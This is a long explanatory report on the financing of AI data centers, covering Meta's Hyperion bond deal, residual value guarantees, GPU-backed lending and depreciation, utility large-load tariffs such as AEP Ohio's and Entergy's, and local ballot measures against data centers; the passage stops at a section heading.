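Meta began building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024 as the sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept 20%. Beignet, the joint venture's financing company, then issued $27.3 billion of bonds against assets of $30.4 billion, according to the March lecture slides *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Blue Owl's price implies total equity of about $3.1 billion, so a fall of a little more than 10% in the project's value would eliminate the owners' equity.

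The $30 billion probably doesn't include the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's standard costs, the buildings and power infrastructure for a 2.06-gigawatt campus would cost about $27 billion, and the IT equipment another $58 billion. If Meta leaves, the lenders will have a claim on the buildings and power equipment, but a buyer would have to install its own IT equipment.

Meta will rent the campus under five successive four-year leases that start in 2029 and could run to 2049, when the bonds mature. Rent for the first four years is about $12.3 billion, less than half the debt. Meta can give up all or part of the campus in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045. A generation of chips stays in use for about four years, so Meta can decide whether to stay at about the time it would have to buy new ones.

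Few lenders would put up $27 billion on the strength of a four-year lease. Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if it leaves and the building sells for less than an agreed sum:

payment = max(0, guaranteed value − sale value)

The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and declines over time, according to Meta filings quoted in the Moody's report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Gonzales and Drake, 2026). The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, so it applies on every date when Meta can leave early.

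Meta carries most of the construction risk as well. It owes rent from June 1, 2029 even if the work is late, though it gradually gets that money back as credits. It also pays any costs above 105% of the budget. These terms appear in findvalue23, in *Study*, a summary of the deal.

This arrangement costs Meta more than borrowing in its own name. The bonds pay 6.58%, about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's ordinary bonds, and the difference adds $5.7 billion of interest over the life of the bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the deal is still worthwhile for the company, because investors value Meta as a fast-growing software business and might pay less for its shares if it carried the debt itself.

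The project has little cash to spare. Schmedders (2026) reports in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that the September version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper puts the cash available at $1.12 for every $1 due on the debt. Cash could therefore fall by about 11% before it stopped covering the payments. That margin matters most if Meta gives up part of the campus and the rent falls.

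### What happens if Meta leaves

Suppose Meta leaves when the guaranteed value is $20 billion, the campus sells for $12 billion, and Beignet still owes $19 billion. Meta pays the $8 billion difference, the lenders get all their money back, and the owners divide the last $1 billion. The result changes if the contract caps Meta's payment at, for example, $5 billion:

| | Meta pays the full shortfall | Payment capped at $5 billion |
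|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Meta's payment | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| Lenders receive, of $19 billion owed | $19 billion | $17 billion |
| Owners receive | $1 billion | nothing |

Meta's filing for September 2025 describes the payment as capped, but its next filing gives the maximum as the whole shortfall. If the maximum is the whole shortfall, the cap would protect Meta very little. But the filings measure the shortfall against the campus's "fair value", while Van Nieuwerburgh uses the sale price, and the two could differ in a falling market. If an appraiser valued the campus at $15 billion and it sold for $12 billion, a guarantee based on fair value would pay only $5 billion, and the lenders would lose $2 billion, the same amount as under the cap.

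The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. In this example, leaving costs $8 billion, while staying four more years costs $12.3 billion if rent is unchanged. Meta would be better off leaving only if it valued those four years at less than $4.3 billion, ignoring anything it might owe at the next renewal. Leaving costs the most when data center prices are low, which is also when Meta would be most likely to want to leave.

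The lenders therefore rely mostly on Meta's credit. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on Hyperion, includes it among deals in which the bond's rating follows the tenant's. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta. When S&P later changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Beignet and for Sopaipilla, a company that had borrowed about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas.

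### What balance sheets leave out

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease renewal as a liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Gonzales and Drake take to mean a chance above 70%. It records a guarantee only if it will probably leave and have to pay. If Meta has a 60% chance of renewing, it can leave both off its balance sheet, even though its expected cost on the figures above would be 0.6 × $12.3 billion + 0.4 × $8 billion, or about $10.6 billion.

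Van Nieuwerburgh calls this gap a "probability vacuum" and argues that one of the two obligations is certain to arise. This is slightly overstated, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for more than the guaranteed value. According to IFR, which covers the bond market, S&P expects the campus to be worth that much and so counts none of the guarantee as debt. Moody's may instead add an expected payment to Meta's debt. The agencies disagree about what an empty data center of this size would sell for, and they have few comparable sales to go by.

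Gonzales and Drake counted $969 billion of lease commitments at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not begun and so were not yet on their balance sheets. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) reports that commitments for leases that have not begun have since roughly doubled, to about $1.3 trillion. Microsoft's share reached $329.1 billion, according to 9fin's *Off balance sheet on the mind*. Morgan Stanley also counted $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments in August at the hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). In November the Federal Reserve put all such commitments at seven companies at $3 trillion, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

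Most of these leases will appear on balance sheets when they begin, so a careful investor can already allow for them. The lease totals are less informative about renewals. In November 2025, Oracle had $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to filings that Hudson Labs quotes. That total includes nearly everything Oracle could owe on those leases, but for Hyperion, only four of a possible twenty years are counted.

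### Loans against chips

Lenders to specialist computing companies (neoclouds) have weaker protection than Hyperion's lenders. Stefan Hepp estimates, in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, that these companies have borrowed about $35 billion against GPUs and other assets. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that each of that company's loans relies on particular customer contracts. One loan advances 90% against one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against another, reportedly OpenAI's. The lenders have first claim on the cash from each deal, but the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing.

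Some loans also outlast the customer contracts that support them. Schmedders found that one CoreWeave loan runs about 24 months longer than the average contract supporting it. During those two years, the lenders depend on new customers or on the resale value of the chips. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so a decision by Microsoft could affect several loans.

### The dispute over how long chips last

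Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that technology companies were exaggerating the useful lives of their chips. Nvidia releases new products every two or three years, while its customers often spread a chip's cost over five or six. Burry estimated that hyperscalers would understate depreciation, the yearly charge for an asset's loss of value, by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Spreading the cost of $100 billion of chips over six years instead of three cuts the yearly charge from $33.3 billion to $16.7 billion, which changes reported profit but not the cash that comes in.

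Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years based on experience, and that its A100 chips, launched in 2020, were still in heavy use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that when a contract for some H100 chips ended, another customer immediately rented them at 95% of the original price. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without creating much value. He is right on this narrow point, because a GPU can be worth running at a rent that will never repay its purchase price.

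Rents are better evidence, and they currently support Nvidia and CoreWeave's position. If H100 rents have risen as much as GPU rents overall since October 2025, they are now about 56% of their late 2023 level. An H100 bought in late 2023 would by now have lost all its book value if depreciated over three years, but only half if depreciated over six. But today's rents reflect a shortage, and they could fall quickly if it ended. Resale prices are harder to find, and Hepp argues that nobody yet knows what a used GPU is worth.

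A lender needs the chips to hold their value for as long as the loan is outstanding. Suppose a neocloud borrows $90 million to buy $100 million of chips and repays it in five equal yearly installments:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan still owed | $72 million | $54 million | $36 million |
| Chip value, six-year life | $83 million | $67 million | $50 million |
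| Chip value, three-year life | $67 million | $33 million | nothing |

If chips last six years, the lender could recover its money by selling them at any of these dates. If they last three, the lender would be short by $5 million after one year and $21 million after two. Faster repayment would reduce the risk, and the slides show that some chip-backed loans have larger repayments in the early years.

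### When suppliers guarantee their customers

Suppliers have taken on some of the risk where lenders doubt that the customer will pay or that the chips will hold their value. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal under which it will buy, through early 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the company would sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, would cover any shortfall for the senior lenders but not for the junior lenders, who would depend on what the chips sold for.

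Hepp points out that Broadcom's guarantee is weakest when the lenders would need it. If Anthropic could not pay, other labs might be in trouble too, and Broadcom would be losing orders just as it had to honor the guarantee. Hepp compares Broadcom's position to that of the bond insurers that guaranteed mortgage securities before 2008.

Alphabet is in a stronger position. By the end of September it had guaranteed $48 billion of other companies' data center leases, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, and had promised another $27.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent but also takes over the space, which it might welcome during a shortage but wouldn't need in a glut.

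Circular financing makes it harder to judge whether a customer can pay. Suppose a lab has agreed to pay a neocloud $4 billion a year and the neocloud owes its lenders $3 billion a year, so the neocloud appears to have $1.33 for every $1 due. But suppose the lab earns only $2.5 billion of that from its own customers and gets the rest from a chipmaker that invests in it. If the chipmaker stopped investing, the neocloud would have 83 cents for every $1 due. The chipmaker would lose sales at the same time, because the neocloud buys its chips.

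Real arrangements can involve more companies. Google invests in Anthropic, supports some of its leases and has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing until June 2029, according to *The AI infrastructure financing loop* (2026), a blog post. SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic. Each deal may make commercial sense, but the companies' forecasts all depend on sales of AI.

Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), describes a borrowing cycle that can reverse. Long-term contracts raise a company's value, a higher value lets it borrow more, and the loans pay for more infrastructure. If investors start to doubt the contracts, valuations and borrowing fall together.

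### From a lab to an insurer

Suppose a lab goes bankrupt and stops paying the neocloud that rents it chips. The neocloud owes $5 billion on those chips to an insurer with first claim on them and $2 billion to a private credit fund with second claim. No other customer will rent the chips, so the neocloud defaults. If the chips then sell for $4 billion, the insurer loses $1 billion and the fund loses its entire $2 billion.

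The fund may have borrowed too. In the podcast that 许 translated, Van Nieuwerburgh said the private credit industry's borrowing equals about half its assets. If the fund had raised half its $2 billion from a bank, its investors would lose the first $1 billion and the bank could lose the other $1 billion. But if the chips sold for $6 billion, the insurer and the bank would get all their money back, and only the fund's investors would lose money. The price of used chips mostly determines how far losses from the default spread, and that price would be lowest if several labs failed together.

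A cut in spending can spread losses without any default. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that a hyperscaler needing less computing would move work from leased data centers to ones it owns, leaving landlords with empty space. The European Central Bank warned in November that several AI investments could lose value at once. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a paper published by the BIS, reports that banks provide credit lines to many of the financing vehicles, so trouble refinancing one could spread to a bank.

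More cautious lending could also reduce construction sharply. A neocloud with $1 billion of its own can buy $10 billion of equipment if lenders provide 90% of the price, but only $3.3 billion if they provide 70%. Its orders would fall by two-thirds even if it had never missed a payment. The cut would mainly affect neoclouds and the labs that rent from them.

### The case that the system can absorb the losses

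Hepp tested a severe fall in confidence, in which AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Credit losses were only $60 billion to $140 billion, because a fall in share prices doesn't stop a solvent tenant from paying rent. The test covers about $1.07 trillion of debt, nearly half of which is hyperscalers' own bonds. If those bonds were repaid in full, a $140 billion loss would be about a quarter of the remaining debt, so the test isn't especially optimistic about data center and chip loans.

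The losses would fall first on private credit funds and specialized infrastructure funds, and through them on pension plans, endowments and private equity-owned insurers. Banks usually have a claim on the collateral ahead of these funds. Many of the lenders don't depend on short-term funding, so they would not be forced to sell in a panic. Van Nieuwerburgh draws a similar comparison with 2008, when investment vehicles used short-term borrowing to hold long-term mortgages. Hyperion's bonds, by contrast, last as long as its leases could run. Such long bonds have also reduced the amount of data center debt that companies must soon refinance, according to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026).

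Estimates of the total debt are much less certain. Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count is about $1.4 trillion in structures like Hyperion's, of which banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion. Hepp counts $545 billion, excluding hyperscaler bonds. The two counts may not cover the same debts. If lenders lost a quarter of the $1.4 trillion, they would lose about $350 billion, and banks could bear a larger share of it. Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't think anyone can yet tell whether a bust would resemble 2001, when shareholders took most of the losses, or 2008, when banks did.

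Small credit losses could still do economic damage if they appeared slowly. Private loans rarely trade, and funds revalue them only occasionally. Hepp expects a decline to show up over many months as delayed projects, failed refinancings and weaker fundraising. That would give banks time to adjust, but neoclouds could be short of credit throughout.

### What companies would have to disclose

To assess a residual value guarantee, investors need to know the guaranteed value at each renewal date, any cap on the payment and how the building will be valued. Gonzales and Drake also want to see changes in the expected payment, even when a company thinks it probably won't have to pay. This information would show how much of a loss at Hyperion would fall on Meta and how much on bondholders. Beignet sold its bonds in a private market and doesn't have to file annual financial reports with the US Securities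 and Exchange Commission.

Van Nieuwerburgh proposes that regulators record who owns each large project, who holds its debt, who signed the lease and who guaranteed it. Hepp's view that most losses would stay outside the banking system would be hard to defend if banks held $700 billion of the debt, including many of the riskier claims. It would be much more convincing if they held mainly senior claims on projects with financially strong tenants.

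A ten-year contract offers a lender little protection if the customer can cancel on 90 days' notice. Neoclouds could publish their customers' cancellation rights, and labs could report how much of their computing bill they pay from sales rather than investors' money.

The dispute over chips would take the least new information to resolve. Neoclouds already know what they charge when a contract ends and they rent the same chips to another customer. If they published those rents by chip model and age, lenders could see whether Intrator's 95% figure was typical.

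## Who pays for power plants and grid lines if the demand does not come

Like Hyperion's bondholders, the local electric utility is relying on Meta to stay in Louisiana. The utility, Entergy Louisiana, is building gas plants and a transmission line for the campus. If Meta leaves before it has paid for them, regulators will have to divide the remaining cost between Entergy's shareholders and its other customers. Many US utilities now try to limit this risk with large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very big electricity users that usually include long contracts, minimum payments and exit fees.

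### How a utility recovers its costs

For each power plant or line it has built, a regulated utility charges its customers every year

yearly charge = part of the cost recovered that year + allowed return × cost not yet recovered

plus fuel, staff and taxes. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for one data center and recovers it evenly over 30 years, at about $33 million a year. If the data center leaves at the end of a 15-year contract, $500 million is still unpaid. At an assumed return of 8%, other customers would also owe $320 million in returns while they paid it off. For a utility with a million customers, that is about $820 each over 15 years, unless the utility finds another use for the equipment.

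Contract terms can move some of this cost back to the data center. The table leaves out returns and is based on an assumed minimum payment of 85% of the full yearly charge.

| What happens | Data center pays | Left for others |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves after 5 years and owes nothing more | $167 million | $833 million |
| It leaves after 5 years and pays an exit fee of three years' minimum payments | $252 million | $748 million |
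| It goes bankrupt after 5 years, and the utility keeps collateral worth half of 15 years' minimum payments | $379 million | $621 million |
| It stops using power after 5 years but makes minimum payments until year 15 | $450 million | $550 million |
| It pays in full for 15 years | $500 million | $500 million |
| It pays in full for 15 years, and the utility recovers the whole cost in that time | $1 billion | nothing |

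Minimum payments, collateral and exit fees protect other customers if the data center leaves early. Only a longer contract or faster cost recovery would protect them during the second 15 years.

Regulators can make a utility's shareholders absorb part of a loss, but customers often can't tell in advance whether regulators will do so. Scott Engstrom of the software company GridX told Utility Dive that a failed customer could leave a gap of $100 million or $500 million, and asked whether customers or shareholders would have to fill it. A cooperative has no separate shareholders to share the loss, because its customers own it. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expects data centers to account for more than 95% of its energy sales by 2032, so a loss would be spread over the small share of sales made to other members.

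### How one project becomes several forecasts

Utilities have to order equipment long before they know which data centers will open. Waits for new gas turbines have reached five to seven years, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026).

Suppose a developer wants to build one 500-megawatt data center but asks four utilities for a connection. If each utility adds 500 megawatts to its forecast, the combined forecasts rise by 2,000 megawatts, which is 1,500 more than the data center needs. The total would be right if each utility counted a quarter of the request, but none of them can see the other utilities' queues.

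Extra requests cost very little, since even a $100,000 fee to have a utility study one is a tiny fraction of the roughly $20 billion that a 500-megawatt campus costs. Utilities also earn a return on what they build, which gives them less reason to question a high forecast.

In 1999 the US coal industry predicted that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. According to Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, companies then built hundreds of unneeded power plants and investors lost money. Lovins, who has long argued for energy efficiency over new fossil-fuel and nuclear plants, expects AI to lead to the same mistake. When a regulated utility overbuilds, its customers can bear more of the loss.

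### AEP Ohio's data-center tariff

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. By May 2024, more than 50 customers were waiting for 30,000 megawatts, about three times AEP Ohio's recent peak demand. The utility asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio for a special tariff, and the parties to the case produced two rival settlements. The table compares the settlements using the commission's order, which Walmart (2025) filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case.

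| | AEP Ohio's settlement | Technology companies' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| New users covered | Data centers above 25 megawatts | Any user above 50 megawatts at one site where the grid is short of capacity |
| Highest minimum payment | 85% of contracted capacity | 75% to 85%, lower for longer contracts |
| Contract length | Up to 4 years of growth, then 8 years | Up to 4 years of growth, then 8, 10 or 12 years |
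| Fee for leaving early | Three years' minimum payments | One year's payments or none, depending on the contract |
| Capacity a customer can pass to another | 25% | 50% |

The technology companies argued that their version treated industries equally and would not discourage investment. Amazon's cloud business said it had spent $10.3 billion in Ohio from 2015 to 2023 and planned another $7.8 billion by 2030. AEP Ohio replied that imposing the terms on every large user could drive away factories, which create more jobs than data centers. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, sided with the utility. Its *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that the proposal from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would have shifted more costs onto household bills.

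The commission adopted AEP Ohio's settlement on July 9, 2025 (PUCO 2025), and the tariff took effect two weeks later. Under the formula in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the full 85% minimum applies only to data centers of about 117 megawatts or more. The minimum is 60% for a data center just above 25 megawatts and 77% at 75 megawatts. The minimum mainly protects AEP Ohio's investment in power lines, since data centers in Ohio can buy their electricity from other suppliers.

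The 12-year term is also a maximum, made up of up to four years in which the data center grows to full size and eight years after that. Contracted capacity starts at no less than half the final amount, so a large customer's minimum payments over 12 years could equal only about 9.2 years of payments at full capacity.

A customer can leave five years after the growth period if it pays an exit fee of 36 months of minimum charges. Leaving then saves nothing on minimum charges, because the five years already paid and the three years in the fee add up to the eight years a customer pays for if it stays to the end of the term.

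AEP Ohio also requires collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the full term. A customer is exempt only if it has both a high credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Suppose grid charges are $10 a month per kilowatt. A 200-megawatt campus would then owe at least $220 million over 12 years and, unless exempt, have to provide about $110 million in collateral or guarantees. If the customer went bankrupt after paying $50 million, the utility could collect the $110 million, leaving about $60 million unpaid. A customer that cancels before its connection is ready has to reimburse the full cost of building it.

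### Why the queue shrank

By February 2026, customers had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, 81% less than the original 30,000. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* reports the figure from a letter AEP Ohio sent to regulators. The utility credits the tariff for the drop, but its filings to PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., suggest a more complicated explanation.

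| Date | What AEP counted in Ohio | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | All requests | 35 |
| October 2024 | Requests whose developers controlled the land | 11.2 |
| September 2025 | All requests | 38 |
| September 2025 | Requests for a formal, paid study | 13.0 |
| February 2026 | Signed contracts | 5.6 |

The 2024 figures come from AEP's *2024 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2024) and the September 2025 figures from AEP (2025). Nine months before the tariff took effect, developers controlled land for only about a third of the requests. Many of the others probably had little chance of being built, and the tariff's land requirement and study fee removed them from the queue without changing real demand much.

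The fall from 13.0 to 5.6 gigawatts is better evidence that the financial terms mattered, because these developers had land and had paid for a study. But AEP did not expect them to start using power until 2031, so some may have left because of the wait. Others may have gone to a different utility, in which case Ohio's forecast improved without a fall in national demand.

To prepare a forecast for PJM, AEP multiplied the 13.0 gigawatts by 85%, the minimum payment in the tariff, and reported 11.1 gigawatts. That percentage determines how much a customer pays after signing a contract, but it doesn't measure how likely a customer is to sign. In the end, developers signed for only 43% of the capacity they had asked AEP Ohio to study.

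The Ohio manufacturers' association had already accused AEP Ohio of inflating its forecast by at least 3.3 gigawatts and treating speculative requests as guaranteed demand, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The number of signed contracts supports the claim that the forecast was too high, but doesn't establish whether AEP Ohio inflated it deliberately.

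The tariff did not keep large projects away. Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose 22% to 84 gigawatts in October 2026, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio. That project is nearly twice as large as everything developers had signed for in February. AEP's forecast now includes fewer doubtful small projects but depends much more on one very large customer. The company plans to spend $100 billion over five years, partly to serve data centers.

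### Entergy's gas plants for Meta

Louisiana's Public Service Commission voted 4–1 on August 20, 2025, to approve three gas plants for Hyperion with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts. The Lens put the cost at $3.2 billion for the plants and $550 million for a transmission line. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) lists the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association among the settlement's supporters. Other environmental groups, consumer advocates and industrial customers opposed it, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

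Meta's electricity contract lasts 15 years, while a gas plant can run for 30 or more. If Entergy recovers the plants' cost evenly over 30 years and the line's over 40, about $1.9 billion will still be unpaid when the contract ends. Supporters say Entergy will have to replace old plants by 2041 anyway and could use the plants built for Meta to do so. Meta would then have paid for half of the replacements, and other customers could benefit from its departure.

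The actual contract may recover the cost faster, but outsiders can't check because Entergy filed some of the settlement's details under seal. The public version of *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel* omits even the size of the data center's electricity demand.

Entergy now wants to build seven more gas plants for the campus. If each costs the same as the first three did on average, all ten would cost about $10.7 billion, and $5.3 billion would be unpaid after 15 years. The final cost could be higher, since one of the plants is already over its original budget, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026). The argument that Entergy could use the plants elsewhere is also much weaker for ten than for three.

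The commission is due to vote on the seven plants on December 16, 2026. Opponents have asked a court to stop the vote because they say the commission adopted its fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). Arbaje (2026) argues in *Meta hides data center info* that the expansion moves more risk onto Entergy's customers while Meta withholds information they need to judge it.

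Meta can leave the campus buildings when its first leases end in 2033, but its electricity contract would still have about eight years left. If Meta still had to make minimum payments under that contract, it would owe them on top of its guarantee to bondholders. That extra cost would be gone by 2041, when the electricity contract and one of the leases end at about the same time. Meta could then leave both, and Entergy would have to recover the rest of its money elsewhere.

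### Costs that spread beyond one utility

A large-load tariff determines who pays one utility's costs, but an inflated forecast can raise bills across a region. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years, and it buys enough capacity to meet forecast demand. If the forecast includes data centers that never open, customers pay for capacity they don't need. At an illustrative price of $300 a day per megawatt, 3.3 gigawatts of unneeded capacity would cost about $360 million a year. The extra demand would also raise the price of the capacity customers do need.

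Crosier and colleagues note that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centers expected to open in 2027 and 2028. The next auction, in July 2026, attracted only about 525 megawatts of new supply for 2028–29, although forecast demand for that year had risen by roughly 2,000 megawatts. So for now, PJM's customers are paying for a shortage of power plants more than for a surplus.

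Leaving the risk to private investors doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may build too little. *AI for AI* models a market like that of Texas, where investors decide whether to build plants. A new plant lowers the price that the investor's other plants receive, and an uncertain demand forecast makes the investment riskier. If no one built anything, the model's average wholesale price would rise from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in ten years. An unreliable forecast can therefore raise customers' bills whether it leads to unneeded plants or to a shortage.

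Household bills can rise even when data centers pay the full cost of serving them. A Virginia state study, summarized in Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), found that data centers were paying that cost under existing rates. The study still estimated that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill, because new plants and lines cost more and greater demand raises energy prices.

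### New rules in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, about three dozen US utilities had adopted large-load tariffs. Virginia approved one of the strictest, for Dominion Energy, in November 2025. Starting January 1, 2027, it will require new users above 25 megawatts to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted grid capacity and 60% of their contracted generation. The minimum payments from a customer that used no power would cover only about 28% of a power plant's cost if Dominion recovered that cost over 30 years.

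AEP's utilities have similar tariffs in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia, according to Utility Dive. West Virginia still approved a $2.5 billion gas plant for another company's utilities in November 2026, over objections that the demand forecast was uncertain and customers might bear the risk. Utility Dive's *West Virginia greenlights $2.5B gas plant* (2026) also reports a $1.7 billion data center deal under a new large-load tariff at the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority.

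A data center in Ohio could also raise prices for other customers on a utility's default service by buying power from a private supplier and later returning. Under an order Ohio's utilities commission issued on August 5, 2026, a returning data center must give 180 days' notice and pay the whole cost of the power AEP Ohio buys for it (PUCO, 2026). The commission also cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promised the White House to pay for the power their data centers need. Unlike the pledge, which is voluntary, the order is binding on AEP Ohio.

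States set retail prices, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate power lines and wholesale markets. In August, Ohio's consumer advocate asked FERC to rule on its three-year-old complaint. The advocate said utilities had planned more than $4.3 billion of local lines without adequate oversight since it filed the complaint, according to *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint* (Howland, 2026). A tariff can make a data center pay for a line without establishing that anyone needs it.

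Howland (2026) reports in *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* that PJM will study a SoftBank project in Ohio with roughly 10 gigawatts of data centers and 10.2 gigawatts of gas plants. Under the state agreement approach, a state sponsors new transmission lines and accepts responsibility for their cost. If Ohio does this, its electricity customers will be protected only to the extent that the state can recover that cost from the project.

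### Whether higher charges could strand a data center

These rules change who pays for new power plants and lines. They protect households from some stranded costs but make data centers more expensive to build and abandon. The effect on a site that is already running is small, because electricity makes up only about 17 cents of the $1.44 an hour that the owner in the earlier example needs per GPU. Doubling the price of power would raise the total to $1.61. But the increase would lead the owner to shut the GPU down only if rents fell to between 17 and 34 cents an hour, enough to cover the old price of power but not the new one.

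A minimum payment gives the owner even less reason to shut down a GPU. At $10 a month per kilowatt, grid charges come to about 3 cents an hour for each GPU. If the owner has to pay most of that whether or not the GPU runs, shutting it down saves only about 14 cents an hour instead of 17.

The owner of a finished but empty 200-megawatt campus would be worse off, owing about $20 million a year in minimum payments with no income to cover them. But if the owner had borrowed the full cost of the building and power infrastructure at 7% interest, that debt would cost about $180 million a year. The minimum payments could speed up a bankruptcy, though the debt would be a much larger cause.

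Speculative projects are more sensitive to these terms. A developer with an option on land but no tenant may be able to afford a $100,000 study, but probably can't provide $110 million in collateral. For a company that already has the money for an $8.2 billion campus, the same collateral is a little over 1% of the cost. Higher charges should mostly remove projects that have no customer or financing, but might also stop a few sound projects with narrow margins.

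Meta could probably afford to give Entergy's customers much stronger protection than a 15-year contract when costs are recovered over 30 years. Recovering the cost of the first three plants and the line in 15 years would require about $130 million more a year, or less than 2 cents per GPU-hour at the campus's full planned size.

However, the collateral rules could favor the largest companies. Most hyperscalers have the credit rating and cash to avoid AEP Ohio's requirement, but many neoclouds would have to provide collateral or find a financially stronger company to co-sign. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no public credit ratings, would face the same problem if they built their own sites. Lovins proposes that regulators require developers to back their payments with bonds or insurance, so that insurers price the risk of default. That would protect households better, but weaker companies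 would pay more for the same connection.

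## What local bans do to finished, half-built and planned sites

A data center project that has a tenant, a loan and a power contract can still fail if the town refuses it. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and that 40 of the results went against development. The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia counted 47 such measures for the year to November 13, 46 of which limited data centers (McCauley, 2026). *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, the source of that count, lists four more for December.

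The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, where 325 of 430 voters rejected stricter reviews for large developments. The mayor did not regard the result as a simple referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved both bond measures on their ballot, bringing the year's total to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on December 15.

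The ballot results probably overstate how one-sided opinion is. Citizen petitions produced 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September, so most votes took place where opponents were already organized. But data centers are unpopular elsewhere too. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a poll in which only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data center in their own community.

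### Residents' reasons and developers' replies

Residents object to noise, pollution, water use and the loss of farmland, and many expect to pay for the grid. Fortune (2026) quotes one resident as saying that this cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Residents are also angry about secrecy, because local officials often negotiate for months before telling the public. The objection about water has less support. Even GQG, an asset manager critical of AI spending, concedes that studies have not found concrete evidence of harm to local water security.

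Developers usually respond by offering money and guarantees. One in Pennsylvania has offered $165 million, including $10,000 payments to homeowners. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay higher electricity rates, use less water and stop asking for property tax breaks on new data centers.

### What the measures do

Montminy takes Ballotpedia's count of at least 50 local measures for all of 2026 and sorts them into four groups:

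| Kind of measure | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and moratoriums | 24 | Forbids data centers, often above 25 megawatts, or stops permits for 180 days to a year |
| Advisory questions | 10 | Tells officials what residents want, without binding them |
| Votes on one project | 9 | Approves or rejects a rezoning, bond or development agreement for a named site |
| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | Requires a public vote, a financial guarantee from the developer, or zoning where there was none |

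A 25-megawatt limit excludes any large training campus but allows small data centers. Mandan's measure would apply the limit to combined demand, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a campus into small projects.

If voters reject a rezoning, the developer can be left with land that it may use only for farming. Rejecting bonds affects a project less directly. In a typical deal, the city issues bonds that the company repays, leases the project to the company, and accepts agreed payments in place of property tax. Without the bonds, the company may still have permission to build, but it has to find other financing and may pay more tax.

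### States and Congress

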